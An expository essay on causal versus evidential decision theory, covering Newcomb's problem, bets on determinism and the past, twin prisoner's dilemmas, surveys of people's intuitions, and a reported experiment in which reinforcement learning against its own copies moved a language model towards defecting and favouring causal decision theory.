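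Under EDT, the agent conditions on the act. She supposes that she takes one box, infers what her disposition must be, and from that infers what the predictor probably forecast. Under CDT, she intervenes on the act. She deletes the arrow that leads into it, sets the act by hand and recomputes whatever lies downstream. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use Pearl's definition of this operation. Before the intervention, the probability of a disposition d, a forecast f and an act a together has one factor for each variable, given its direct causes:

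P(d, f, a) = P(d) × P(f | d) × P(a | d)

Setting the act removes its factor and leaves the others alone:

P(d, f | do(a)) = P(d) × P(f | d)

Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to have a one-boxing or a two-boxing disposition, that people always act on their dispositions, and that the predictor reads them correctly nine times in ten. Conditioning on taking one box makes her certain that she has the one-boxing disposition and raises her credence in the million to 0.9, while conditioning on taking both lowers it to 0.1. These credences give the familiar values of $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. If she intervenes, her act is no longer evidence of her disposition. Her credence in the million is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for either act, so one box is worth $500,000 and both are worth $501,000.

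MacDermott and colleagues explain how a researcher could in principle measure the probabilities each theory uses. For EDT, the researcher would only have to watch similar people choose and record what they get. For CDT, the researcher would have to tell people at random which boxes to take, in a way the predictor couldn't have foreseen. Those who take both would average $1,000 more.

One could object that the agent's act will come from the same disposition the predictor studied, and nobody is assigning it at random. A causal decision theorist can reply that doctors randomise treatments to find out what the treatments do, even though patients normally choose their own. This is a fair reply, but it assumes that only an act's effects matter when choosing it, and the diagram can't establish that.

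### What else would have to be different

The altered diagram combines a new act with the old disposition. This combination could occur if people sometimes act out of character by chance, but not if the agent is a deterministic physical system. Deterministic laws, together with the complete state of the world at some early time, allow only one future. For her to have chosen differently, the past would have had to be different or something would have had to break a law of nature.

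Gallow sets this out as a conflict between four plausible claims. If you had chosen differently:

1. there would have been no miracle, meaning no violation of the actual laws;
2. the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same;
3. something that is actually true would have been false;
4. anything that follows from two things that would have been true would also have been true.

The first two claims and the fourth imply that everything would have been exactly as it is, including your choice. That contradicts the third.

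David Lewis gave up the first claim. On his account, if you had chosen differently, the past would have been the same until shortly before your choice, when a "small miracle" would have occurred, such as an extra neuron firing. The philosopher Cian Dorr gives up the second claim and holds that history would have been slightly different all the way back. The differences would mostly be microscopic, but which account is right can still matter to decision theory, because an agent can bet on such things.

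### Betting on the past and on the laws

In Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false*, the draft of a paper from 2014, Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P. P is about the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, and is true if that state and the actual laws of nature together determine that Suzie will now lower her hand. She takes the first bet by raising her hand and the second by lowering it.

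| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower hand | $1 | −$10 |

Suzie is certain that determinism is true, and she considers herself free. Raising her hand is $9 better whether P is true or false, and she can't affect what happened in 10 million BC, so by CDT she should raise it. But she knows in advance that if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1, and if she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1.

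Ahmed reports that everyone he asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred lowering the hand, and that the causal decision theorists among them insisted that their theory must recommend it too. The poll was informal, but the agreement is striking because the same people disagree about Newcomb's problem. CDT would recommend lowering the hand if Suzie crossed out the $10 and the −$10, which she knows she can't get. Ahmed replies that CDT requires her to count them, because she gives some credence to P before she chooses and must use the same credence for both acts.

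Someone could also say that Suzie isn't free if determinism is true, so decision theory doesn't apply to her. Ahmed answers with a version in which the laws only make a match between the ancient state and her act 80 per cent likely. The payoffs for raising her hand are now $3 and −$1, and those for lowering it are $1 and −$3. Raising is $2 better in each column but loses 20 cents on average, while lowering gains 20 cents. This answers the objection but weakens his argument, because without the certainty of losing, the case is much like an ordinary Newcomb problem, where two-boxers are used to hearing that they will do worse on average.

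In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reacts the same way to the original bet, once two confusions are removed. If P only means that the past will make Suzie lower her hand, she can make P false by raising it, and CDT doesn't require her to hold P fixed. So P has to describe the ancient state directly, without mentioning her hand. And if Billy settles the bet by watching what she does, her winnings depend on her hand and not on the ancient state. Schwarz removes both problems by supposing that she simply wants the world to have been in one of the states that P describes, and also likes raising her hand. The ancient state is then in effect a forecast, and he is inclined to say she should raise her hand.

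He finds a second case of Ahmed's much more worrying. An agent has strong evidence for a deterministic theory S and wants to tell the truth. Raising her hand affirms S and lowering it denies S. Surely she should raise it. Now let DL be the claim that S and the state of the world 10,000 years ago together entail that she will lower her hand. Her statement will then be:

| | DL is true | DL is false |
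|---|---|---|
| Raise hand (affirm S) | certainly false | probably true |
| Lower hand (deny S) | probably false | certainly true |

The two certainties arise because in those cases she has done something that S rules out, so S must be false. Lowering her hand gives her a better chance of telling the truth in both columns, and she can't affect DL. So if she holds the past fixed, CDT recommends denying a theory that she is almost sure is true.

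She could hold the laws fixed instead, as Dorr would, and affirm S. But Adam Elga (2022), in *Confession of a Causal Decision Theorist*, argues that a problem remains, because no single way of supposing that she acts differently lets CDT both endorse well-supported laws and recommend two-boxing when the payoffs in a Newcomb problem depend on those laws. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT by treating laws as predictors and stressing that an option's value can depend on what the agent expects to choose. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, trace the problem to the standard theory of counterfactuals, and one of their two repairs adds impossible worlds to that theory. They also propose a modified theory, Selective CDT, but Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that it always recommends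 taking both boxes, which was the original reason for adopting CDT.

### Keeping both the past and the laws

Gallow wants to keep the past and the laws fixed together. Suppose you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever violates them. Bet A pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet B pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is. You should obviously take A. But on Lewis's account, if you take A, B would have come with a miracle and paid $11. If you take B, A would have come with a miracle and paid nothing. So B looks a dollar better either way. The same problem arises for Dorr's account if we replace "no miracle" with "the initial conditions were such-and-such".

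Gallow's solution depends on the rule that a causal model is correct only if its variables could take any combination of values. A model containing your act and whether there is a miracle meets this condition. Your act has no influence on whether there is a miracle, so if we change the act in the model, there is still no miracle. Similarly, in a model containing your act and the initial conditions, changing the act leaves the initial conditions the same. You should therefore take A in both versions of the bet. But no correct model contains all three variables, because the actual initial conditions and unbroken laws allow only one act. So Gallow gives up the fourth claim. If you had chosen differently, there would have been no miracle, and the initial conditions would have been the same, but the theory does not determine whether both would have been true together.

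In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* (2023), Schwarz raises eleven objections. The most important one for decisions concerns combining bets. On Gallow's theory, you should accept a bet that pays off if there is no miracle, and another that pays off if the initial conditions were the ones you are sure of. But if someone combines them into one bet, the theory doesn't determine whether you should accept it.

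Another objection uses a less specific description of the laws. Suppose they contain a constant that is actually 1 but could have been 0, and that a value of 0 would have led from the same beginning to a history in which you chose differently and some famous event never happened. We can build a model that includes the general form of the laws but not the constant. Every combination of values for the model's variables is possible, so it passes Gallow's test, and it implies that if you had bet against the famous event, the event would never have happened. In the comments, Gallow is open to restricting causal models to suitably natural variables. Such a restriction might exclude this model, but someone would have to specify the restriction.

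None of this clearly helps EDT. In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz describes an agent with strong evidence both for the laws and for an ancient state that, given those laws, entails that she will lower her arm. She can affirm the conjunction of the two by lowering her arm or deny it by raising her arm. Given her evidence, she should affirm it. But if she raises her arm, the conjunction is false and her denial is certainly true, whereas if she lowers it, her affirmation is only probably true. So according to EDT, she should deny what she firmly believes. An evidentialist might not mind, since anyone who denies the conjunction this way will be right.

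Schwarz also considers a solution that resembles Pearl's diagrams, in which the laws themselves specify what would happen under an intervention, even one that could never occur. The agent could then treat the ancient state and the laws as given and say that if she raised her arm, she would be speaking falsely. But the situation she imagines is contradictory, because it combines the laws and the ancient state with a raised arm, and it is unclear how much anyone should value such an outcome. In his later post on Ahmed's book, Schwarz leans towards the view that there is no fact about what to do in these cases.

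### A twin in another room

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who rejects CDT, describes a case that doesn't involve bets on ancient history. The authorities make a perfect copy of an agent that is a deterministic computer program. They put the two far apart and give them exactly the same inputs. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000 for itself. The agent cares only about its own money, so it can't avoid the problem the way Neal's simulated chooser could.

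If the agent is 1% confident that its copy will send the million, then by the causal formula sending is worth $10,000 and keeping is worth $11,000. Carlsmith objects that the agent shouldn't expect either amount. Barring a malfunction, the two will do the same thing, so the agent will get $1,000,000 if it sends and $1,000 if it keeps.

Carlsmith goes further and says that the agent controls what its copy does. Suppose each room has a whiteboard. The agent can make words appear on the distant board by writing them on its own, and it couldn't make the boards differ even for $10,000,000. He thinks this control extends even to the past. If the authorities made the copy on Monday and the choice comes on Friday, there was already a fact on Monday about what the program would do. On Friday the agent settles what that fact always was, and running an untouched backup from Monday would confirm it.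 The agent doesn't change the past the way someone changes what is in a fridge, but if determinism is true, nobody can change the future that way either, and we still say that people control it.

The comparison with the future is the most interesting part of the argument, and it makes the ordinary idea of control seem less secure. But this kind of control is odd, because nothing passes between the rooms and the agent and the copy control each other equally. Carlsmith accepts this and calls the situation extremely weird.

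A causal decision theorist can grant every fact about the whiteboards. Carlsmith says that the outcomes in which the two act differently "just aren't on the table", because they are impossible. But given how both programs started, one of the two matching outcomes is also impossible. If impossibility were enough to exclude an outcome, the agent would have nothing left to deliberate about. Carlsmith keeps both matching outcomes because, for all the agent knows, either could be the real one. That is the evidential standard for which outcomes to consider, and a causal decision theorist doesn't accept it. The case therefore doesn't prove causal decision theory wrong, though it is hard to be comfortable with a theory that leaves both programs with $1,000 when each could have had a million.

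### Where to put the intervention

So far, every intervention has been on the act, but Pearl's mathematics doesn't require this. MacDermott and colleagues add a node above each variable for the mechanism that governs it. The mechanism of an act is the agent's decision rule, which replaces the vaguer "disposition" in the small diagram. Intervening on the act cuts it off from the rule and leaves the forecast unchanged, while intervening on the rule changes both the act and the forecast. With the numbers used earlier, intervening on the rule gives the same values as EDT, although the calculation uses only ordinary causal arrows.

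In the twin prisoner's dilemma, we also need to distinguish two senses of setting a rule. Both players run on the same source code, which the computer compiles separately for each. If setting my rule means altering only my own compiled program, my twin's program stays the same and I should defect. If it means altering how the code compiles wherever it runs, my twin's program changes too and I should cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues call the first notion of causation physical and the second logical. On their account, FDT uses the logical notion.

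They also consider a Newcomb problem with two transparent boxes. The first holds a thousand dollars, and the predictor puts a million in the second only if it predicts that the agent would leave the thousand behind if she saw the million. The two approaches that set the rule ignore what she has seen and choose the rule that would have been best before she looked.

| Calculation | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
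|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act (EDT) | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Set the act (CDT) | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Set the rule, physically | One box | One box | Defect |
| Set the rule, logically (FDT) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who always take both transparent boxes average $11,000. People who leave the thousand whenever they see the million average $990,010. But they have to leave behind $1,000 they can see, knowing exactly what each box contains.

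Calling a decision theory "causal" doesn't settle which node to set. A two-boxer can say that the predictor examined the rule before the agent reached the boxes, so setting the rule now means pretending that she can choose her past. A one-boxer can answer that her deliberation is the rule at work, and that an act independent of the rule isn't really her choice. MacDermott and colleagues admit a further problem with the logical version. A researcher could study physical interventions on rules by assigning rules to people at random, but nobody knows, even in principle, how to discover the effects of a logical intervention.

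### Deciding before the forecast

Wolfgang Spohn defended two-boxing from 1976 until he changed his mind. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. He starts with a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and the money doesn't depend on whether you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and because you can foresee this, it is hard to form the intention.

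Spohn thinks the usual diagrams leave out the decision, which is distinct from the bodily act. A decision made before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Every arrow is an ordinary causal one, and deciding to drink is clearly worth it. At noon you drink "without wasting any further thought". He treats Newcomb's problem the same way, with the decision as a common cause of the forecast and the act. His view still differs from EDT. He thinks that someone whose gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke may as well smoke, but that if the desire itself caused the cancer, it would be better not to have the desire.

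The obvious objection is that the agent may first hear about the boxes after the predictor has filled them. Spohn suggests that she was committed to one-boxing all along and only discovers this when she deliberates, just as people have a settled view about whether polar bears live in Africa without ever having considered it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account, and it is, because a settled tendency to reach a conclusion isn't obviously a decision. It sounds more like the decision rule that MacDermott and colleagues put in their graphs.

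People can also reconsider. If the agent can stand in front of the boxes and ask whether to go through with her earlier decision, that decision is one more fact about the past, and the dominance argument applies again. Spohn replies that being decided includes refusing to reconsider, and that anyone who expects to decide again later hasn't really decided yet. This defines what he means by a decision, but it doesn't show that people can make one and stick to it when they have an obvious reason to abandon it. Schwarz describes an agent who binds herself in advance as turning her later self into an automaton, which carries out the plan without choosing. On his view, a rational agent might end up taking one box this way, but she couldn't rationally decide to take it while standing there. If he is right, Spohn and the two-boxers agree about what to decide before the forecast, and disagree only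 about whether any decision remains afterwards.

### Causation from the deliberator's side

The arguments so far assume that we can first work out what causes what and then ask whether choices should depend on it. Huw Price (2011) reverses this order in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*. He draws on Lewis's own view of chance, on which nothing deserves the name "chance" unless knowing about it could constrain a rational person's credences. Price similarly says that a belief is causal because it constrains the conditional credences an agent should use when deliberating. On this view, if she should still expect the million on the supposition that she takes one box, she should regard her choice as influencing what is in the box, so CDT and EDT can't disagree.

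Lewis allowed that someone with a trustworthy crystal ball should believe it even when the known chances make the predicted outcome unlikely. The philosopher Ned Hall suggested instead that the crystal ball shows the chances to be strange. Price extends this to Newcomb's problem, arguing that if the predictor is practically supernatural, the causation is strange and the agent should take one box. In more realistic cases, Price sides with the two-boxers. Ahmed describes an earlier version of this view, on which one thing depends causally on another if the two would still be correlated when a free agent directly controlled the second. If a free agent directly controlled whether they smoked, smoking would presumably no longer be correlated with a cancer gene.

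Price expects the objection that this is a verbal trick, and Ahmed makes a similar complaint about the earlier version. If determinism is true, the view can stop CDT from recommending the losing bet only if every act helps to cause all the past events that determined it. Ahmed doubts that anyone who says this is still talking about causation. But he admits that a reader could accept it, keep CDT and conclude that everything we do influences the distant past. Such a reader could no longer defend two-boxing by saying that nobody can affect the past.

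Other philosophers remove the conflict from the opposite side by holding, as Schwarz notes, that a deliberating agent should treat her acts as evidentially independent of the past. Even EDT then recommends taking both boxes. But she would have to set aside the predictor's whole record, including all its correct forecasts about people who deliberated just as she is.

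## Who finds causal decision theory obvious, and what the feeling is worth

Many two-boxers think it is common sense to see a choice as a free act with the past already fixed. But plenty of people understand Newcomb's problem and don't find that view compelling, including Newcomb himself. Benford (2010), who worked with Newcomb and often discussed the problem with him, recalls that Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box: "why fight a God-like being?"

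Nozick tried the problem on friends and students, and reported in 1969 that "to almost everyone it is perfectly clear and obvious what should be done" (quoted in a review of the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem*). But they split almost evenly on the answer, and each side thought the other was being silly. If there is a right answer, about half of these people found the wrong one obvious. So the feeling is a poor guide by itself, and it matters who has it and where it comes from.

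### Philosophers and other people

David Bourget and David Chalmers have twice asked professional philosophers about Newcomb's problem in the PhilPapers Survey. In 2009, 31 per cent of 931 respondents accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 21 per cent one box. The rest included people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough. *2020 PhilPapers survey results* leaves such people out and reports that 39 per cent of the remaining 1,071 philosophers favoured two boxes and 31 per cent one. Among the 48 decision theorists, the figures were 73 and 21 per cent, or roughly 35 people against 10.

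The specialists may favour two boxes because they understand the arguments better, or because people who already like causal reasoning are more likely to become decision theorists. Philosophy undergraduates who answered the 2009 survey were split, with 40 for one box and 35 for both, which fits either explanation.

By contrast, in a 2013 survey of over a thousand users of LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had argued for one-boxing at length, so the users' judgments are far from independent. The same caution applies to decision theorists, who also read one another's work.

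For *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, the decision theory researchers Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected every poll they could find. They found that philosophers tend to choose two boxes and most other groups one, and that the polls with the most respondents come closest to an even split.

### How the question changes the answer

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews three older studies of the public and reports two new experiments.

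| Study | People | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers (1974) | 652 | 74% | 26% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson (1979) | 19 | 89% | 11% |
| Shafir and Tversky (1992) | 40 | 65% | 35% |
| First new experiment | 99 | 85% | 15% |
| Second new experiment | 92 | 34% | 66% |

The *Scientific American* readers chose to write in, and they had just read an argument for each side. MacCrimmon and Larsson had very few participants, some of whom may have thought their choice could affect the earlier prediction. Shafir and Tversky tried to prevent this by telling people a computer program made the predictions from a database of earlier players. Most still took one box. Shafir and Tversky attributed this to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something although they don't believe they can.

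The new experiments replaced the boxes with a game show. The host offers $1,000, which the participant can take or refuse. A machine has already paid $1 million into her bank account if it predicted that she would refuse. The machine has made two million predictions without a mistake. Refusing the money is equivalent to one-boxing. Most people refused in the first experiment, but two thirds took the money in the second.

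For the second experiment, the researchers added a sentence explaining that the machine collects information about people before they arrive, recruited participants from a different website, and changed the comprehension questions. The first experiment's questions covered only what happens when the machine is right, while the second's also covered what happens when it is wrong.

The researchers suspect that the questions mattered most, because Shafir and Tversky had already given a similar explanation of how the predictor worked. They think people tacitly assume that two things so strongly correlated must be causally connected, and that thinking about the machine's possible mistakes breaks this assumption. That may be right, but the questions also took participants through the two-boxer's payoff table just before they chose. A one-boxer could object that the second experiment drew attention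 to outcomes that hadn't happened once in two million tries. Because the researchers made all three changes together, we can't tell from the results which one was responsible. Each experiment also excluded about 71 per cent of its participants for failing to follow instructions or to answer the questions correctly, so neither tells us much about the public.

### The reasons behind the choices

Taking both boxes doesn't make someone a causal decision theorist. Gibbard and Harper distinguish an act's value as news from its utility. A two-boxer who accepts this distinction can say she would love to learn that she had taken only one box, since she would then probably be rich, and still think it wrong to take only one.

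To see whether ordinary two-boxers think this way, the researchers asked participants to imagine waking up after a night out, unable to remember what they had chosen, and to say which choice they would rather learn they had made. Of the 61 two-boxers in the second experiment, 56 wanted to learn that they had taken the thousand. Given the machine's record, that is close to preferring news of winning $1,000 to news of winning $1,000,000. Some may have wanted to hear that they had chosen sensibly, but it is still hard to believe that these two-boxers were making Gibbard and Harper's distinction.

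The researchers also tested whether two-boxers care less about the past in general. Participants imagined a pill that causes either pleasure or pain, and said whether they would rather have taken it in the past six months or take it in the next six. A future-biased person wants pains to be over and pleasures still to come. In the second experiment, the groups hardly differed: 38 per cent of two-boxers and 42 per cent of one-boxers were future-biased. This is only weak evidence about why people take both boxes, because someone can care a lot about the past and still think it irrelevant to what she should do now.

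Some people take both boxes because they hope to outwit the predictor. One commenter on the survey of polls would do everything possible to make the predictor forecast one-boxing and then, in some versions of the problem, take both boxes at the last minute. This plan requires a predictor that can be fooled, but it doesn't require any view about causation. This motive probably doesn't explain the specialists' preference, since they know the problem is set up to prevent such tricks.

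One-boxers also differ in their reasons. When Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, he found that few of the one-boxers were following EDT. They argued that committing to one box would make the predictor likely to put a million in it. After some discussion, many agreed that this argument also supports taking one box when both are transparent, where EDT recommends taking two. So even an accurate poll of people's choices would be a poor guide to which decision theory they accept.

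### How everyday life could teach it

People may find causal decision theory obvious because they have learned to rely on causal reasoning in circumstances where it almost never fails. When someone turns on the heating, her act is evidence that the room will soon be warm, and it is evidence because the heating warms the room. The same is true of most of what people do. An act's causal and evidential values nearly always agree, so a person could live by either theory and do equally well, and her success wouldn't show which theory is right.

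Experience teaches people to distrust raw correlations. People who have just taken aspirin are more likely than others to have a headache, but refusing aspirin for that reason doesn't help. A careful evidentialist learns this too, so the lesson doesn't favour CDT, though it can feel as if it does. She already knows whether her head hurts, so taking aspirin gives her no further evidence of a headache. This argument is known as the tickle defence.

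The same point limits what we can learn from experiments by the psychologists Steven Sloman and York Hagmayer. They told people about correlations, such as one between men doing household chores and being in good health, and varied the explanation. If the chores themselves were healthy exercise, people tended to recommend doing them. If a third factor explained both, far fewer did. Sloman and Hagmayer concluded that people think of their choices as interventions, much as in Pearl's diagrams. But if the third factor is an attitude that a man can notice in himself, EDT gives the same advice as causal decision theory. The experiments show that people don't simply act on correlations, but sensible evidentialists don't recommend that either.

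People sometimes chase good news when they can avoid noticing it. In 1984, the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had students hold an arm in painfully cold water, then exercise and do it again. Before the second attempt, the researchers told them that there were two types of heart, one of which went with a longer life, and that exercise changed people's tolerance of cold in a way that revealed which type they had. Some heard that the better heart made people more tolerant after exercise, and others that it made them less so. Most students shifted in the direction that meant good news, although this couldn't change which heart they had, and most denied having tried to. The denials suggest that the students wouldn't have defended what they were doing, so the experiment isn't good evidence that they accepted EDT.

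Christiano, who compared two-boxing to defecting against a mirror, suggests that even if both theories work equally well in ordinary life, people end up with CDT because it is easier to use. To follow EDT well, an agent needs an accurate picture of herself, because she has to work out what her act is evidence of. If that picture is inaccurate, she would do better with CDT. This explanation is plausible but untested, and much of the public may not have the intuition it explains.

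### A language model trained against its copies

Researchers can control what a language model experiences as it learns. The 2026 research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers trained Kimi on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, using reinforcement learning (RL), which makes high-scoring responses more likely. In one dilemma, two identical stallholders at a fair each decide whether to cut their prices. If both cooperate, each scores 1 point, and if both defect, each scores 0. If only one defects, the defector scores 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

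For each scenario, the researchers sampled 16 responses and gave each one the average score its choice would earn against the other 15. Then they subtracted the group's average from each score. Responses above the average became more likely and those below it less likely.

Suppose 12 of the 16 responses cooperate. A cooperator faces 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors, while a defector faces 12 cooperators and 3 other defectors. Their scores are

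cooperator: (11 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 15 ≈ 0.47

defector: (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.6

Defectors score above the group's average of 0.75 and cooperators score below it, so the training makes defecting more likely and cooperating less likely. This happens with any mix of the two. With k cooperators, a defector's total over the 15 games is 2k and a cooperator's is (k − 1) − (16 − k) = 2k − 17, so defectors are always 17 points ahead. If all 16 responses cooperate, each one equals the average, so the training does nothing to reinforce cooperation, even though everyone scores 1 per game instead of the 0 they would get if all defected. As training went on, the model's average score fell.

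This way of grading compares acts while holding the copies' choices fixed, as CDT does. The result fits a theorem that Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 about situations where an agent's reward depends on its general policy as well as its act. In these situations, a common type of learning agent that explores enough can settle only on policies characteristic of CDT.

So Kimi unsurprisingly learned to defect, but its stated views on decision theory changed too. When the researchers asked it 1,000 times which decision theory was correct, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. They also asked it 130 questions about attitudes from DTBench, a benchmark that Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. On 24 of these, Kimi switched from an answer that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, and on 2 it switched the other way.

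Most of the 24 were about particular situations, including 7 with a predictor and 8 with several parties. Only 3 were abstract. Both of the answers that moved towards EDT were also abstract, so the evidence that Kimi's abstract views changed comes mostly from the direct question. Before training, its favourite alternative to CDT was usually FDT or a related theory, and less often EDT. Two other language models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, named FDT all 100 times.

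In one benchmark question, the researchers asked Kimi whether it agrees more with EDT or CDT, taking the LessWrong survey into account. It chose CDT 12 per cent of the time before training and 25 per cent afterwards. Its answers depended a good deal on the wording, as people's did. After training, Kimi said 18 times out of 20 that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, up from none. But it never said yes when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma.

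The researchers stress that they have shown only that the effect is possible. They used a very simple environment and designed the training to make the effect easy to observe. In more realistic training, the pressure towards CDT might be much weaker, and further training might easily reverse the effect. They have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in models that companies release.

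Kimi could have learned to defect here without learning causal reasoning, although its answers did move towards CDT. Copies have the same probability of cooperating, but they needn't make the same choice on a given run. If Kimi knew that probability exactly, it would learn nothing more about its copy's choice from its own, and EDT would recommend defecting too. EDT would also recommend defecting if Kimi began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Cooperating would then raise the expected probability that the copy cooperates to 2/3, for an expected score of 1/3. Defecting would lower it to 1/3, for an expected score of 2/3.

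Humans don't learn by playing against exact copies of themselves, but the experiment shows that a learner can come to favour CDT without hearing any new argument for it, even while scoring worse than before.

### Explaining the intuitions away

This suggests a debunking argument, which undermines a belief by explaining where it came from. If everyday life would have made CDT seem obvious whether or not it was true, the fact that it seems obvious is hardly any evidence for it. Christiano argues along these lines and concludes that the burden of proof is on CDT's defenders.

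Two-boxers can reply that they have the dominance argument as well as a feeling, and that learning how someone came to accept a premise doesn't show that it is false. That's fair, but the disputed premise is that causal independence is enough for dominance to apply. If a two-boxer's only support for this premise is that it seems obvious, the debunking argument applies to it too.

One-boxing intuitions are at least as easy to debunk. The philosopher Dilip Ninan points out that anyone who really faced the boxes should have some small credence that her choice affects what is in them. Call this credence c. If her choice settles the contents, taking one box gains her $999,000. If it doesn't, taking one box costs her $1,000. By CDT, she should take one box when

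999,000c > 1,000(1 − c)

which simplifies to c > 0.001. A suspicion of one in a thousand is enough, and few people can rule that out just because a story tells them to. Ninan adds that the pull towards one-boxing disappears in medical cases like the smoking lesion, which have the same evidential and causal structure. If people were really following EDT, they should feel it there too.

The game show researchers use this kind of explanation against an argument from popularity. The argument is that most people take one box, that this reveals an evidential intuition, and that a widely shared intuition gives us some reason to accept the theory that fits it. Their second experiment casts doubt on the first step. Also, if one-boxers tacitly assume a causal connection, CDT would approve of their choice.

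Neither explanation covers everyone. Carlsmith understands that nothing passes between the two rooms and still thinks the agent should send its copy the million. Everyday learning doesn't explain much about why decision theorists who have spent years on the alternatives still take both boxes. Among these people, at least, the disagreement has to be about reasons.

### Verdicts and reasons

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes on decision theory, thinks people misuse their intuitions about what to do even when nobody has debunked them. Suppose a friend plays a new dice game at a casino. She explains that the rules were too complicated for her to work out the odds, but it seemed very intuitive that she should play, so it makes sense to give the winning outcomes a higher probability. Her reasoning is clearly backwards, and DiGiovanni thinks decision theorists make the same mistake when they start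 from "obviously I should cooperate with my copy" and look for a theory that implies it.

A verdict that I should do A is a judgment that I have decisive reasons to do A, and the argument depends on this. Any support the verdict gives A must come from those reasons, so the verdict itself adds nothing. By contrast, the principle "if A would certainly have better consequences than B, prefer A" describes something that makes A worth choosing, and it can be convincing without relying on anything deeper.

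This conflicts with the usual understanding of reflective equilibrium, a popular method in which philosophers adjust their general principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together, and each is supposed to support the other. DiGiovanni accepts going back and forth between cases and principles to discover reasons, but denies that verdicts about cases directly support anything.

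DiGiovanni has strong intuitions that the agent should smoke in the smoking lesion and that she should cooperate with an exact twin. The first intuition seems to rest on the idea that deciding isn't a matter of managing the news. The second seems to rest on the twin being logically guaranteed to make the same choice, but acting on that guarantee looks a lot like managing the news. FDT can deliver both verdicts by treating the agent as an algorithm that runs in every copy. That would be a good defence if we had independent grounds for thinking a person is an algorithm. If we believe it only because it lets us cooperate with the twin, DiGiovanni thinks our reasoning is backwards. It might be better to accept some news management.

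A strong intuition could be a sign of good reasons that nobody has managed to put into words. An experienced doctor, for example, may sense that a patient is seriously ill before she can explain why. DiGiovanni allows for this but asks for evidence that the intuition is reliable. The doctor later finds out whether she was right and can learn from her mistakes. A two-boxer who opens the boxes learns how much money she has won, but not whether she chose rationally.

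The argument is less convincing on intuitions about reasons. DiGiovanni holds that these aren't predictions, so it makes no sense to ask whether they are reliable. But a lifetime of ordinary choices could make the principle that only an act's effects matter seem compelling just as easily as it could make two-boxing seem so. If that history discredits the intuition for two-boxing, it seems to discredit the intuition for the principle too.

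People can also be surer of a verdict than of any reason they could give for it. Nearly everyone sees that John shouldn't pay to rig the light in Isaacs and Levinstein's kidnapping case, including people who disagree about what is wrong with paying. A defender of reflective equilibrium will say that telling John to pay counts against a theory, even before anyone has settled why he shouldn't. No verdict about Newcomb's problem is as widely shared, so DiGiovanni's advice seems right, at least there, and a two-boxer needs to defend the claim that causal independence is enough.

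## Cases where naive causal decision theory undercuts its own advice

A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem doesn't need to know how likely the million is, because taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. In most decisions, no act is better in every state, so the answer depends on how likely the agent thinks each state is. Naive CDT uses the credences she had before she started deliberating, which is a mistake if leaning towards an act is evidence about what the act would cause. She can then learn that the theory's advice was bad from the fact that she is following it.

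### The psychopath button

In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, Egan (2005) asks whether Paul should press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button.

Say that pressing is worth +10 to Paul if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and that leaving the button alone is worth 0. Pressing can't turn him into a psychopath, so the causal formula uses his plain credence that he is one. If that credence is 0.05, then

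U(press) = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5

and by naive CDT he should press. But suppose that pressing would make him 0.9 sure that he is a psychopath. With that credence,

U(press) = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89

Suppose also that not pressing the button would lower his credence to 0.02. These numbers are consistent only if Paul starts with a credence of about 0.034 that he will press (0.034 × 0.9 + 0.966 × 0.02 ≈ 0.05). So pressing looks good to him largely because he doesn't expect to do it.

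Egan reports that almost everyone finds pressing irrational. Reactions to his other main case, the murder lesion, are more mixed. Mary is a good shot and wants to kill her rival, but most people who go through with a shooting have a brain lesion that also makes them miss.

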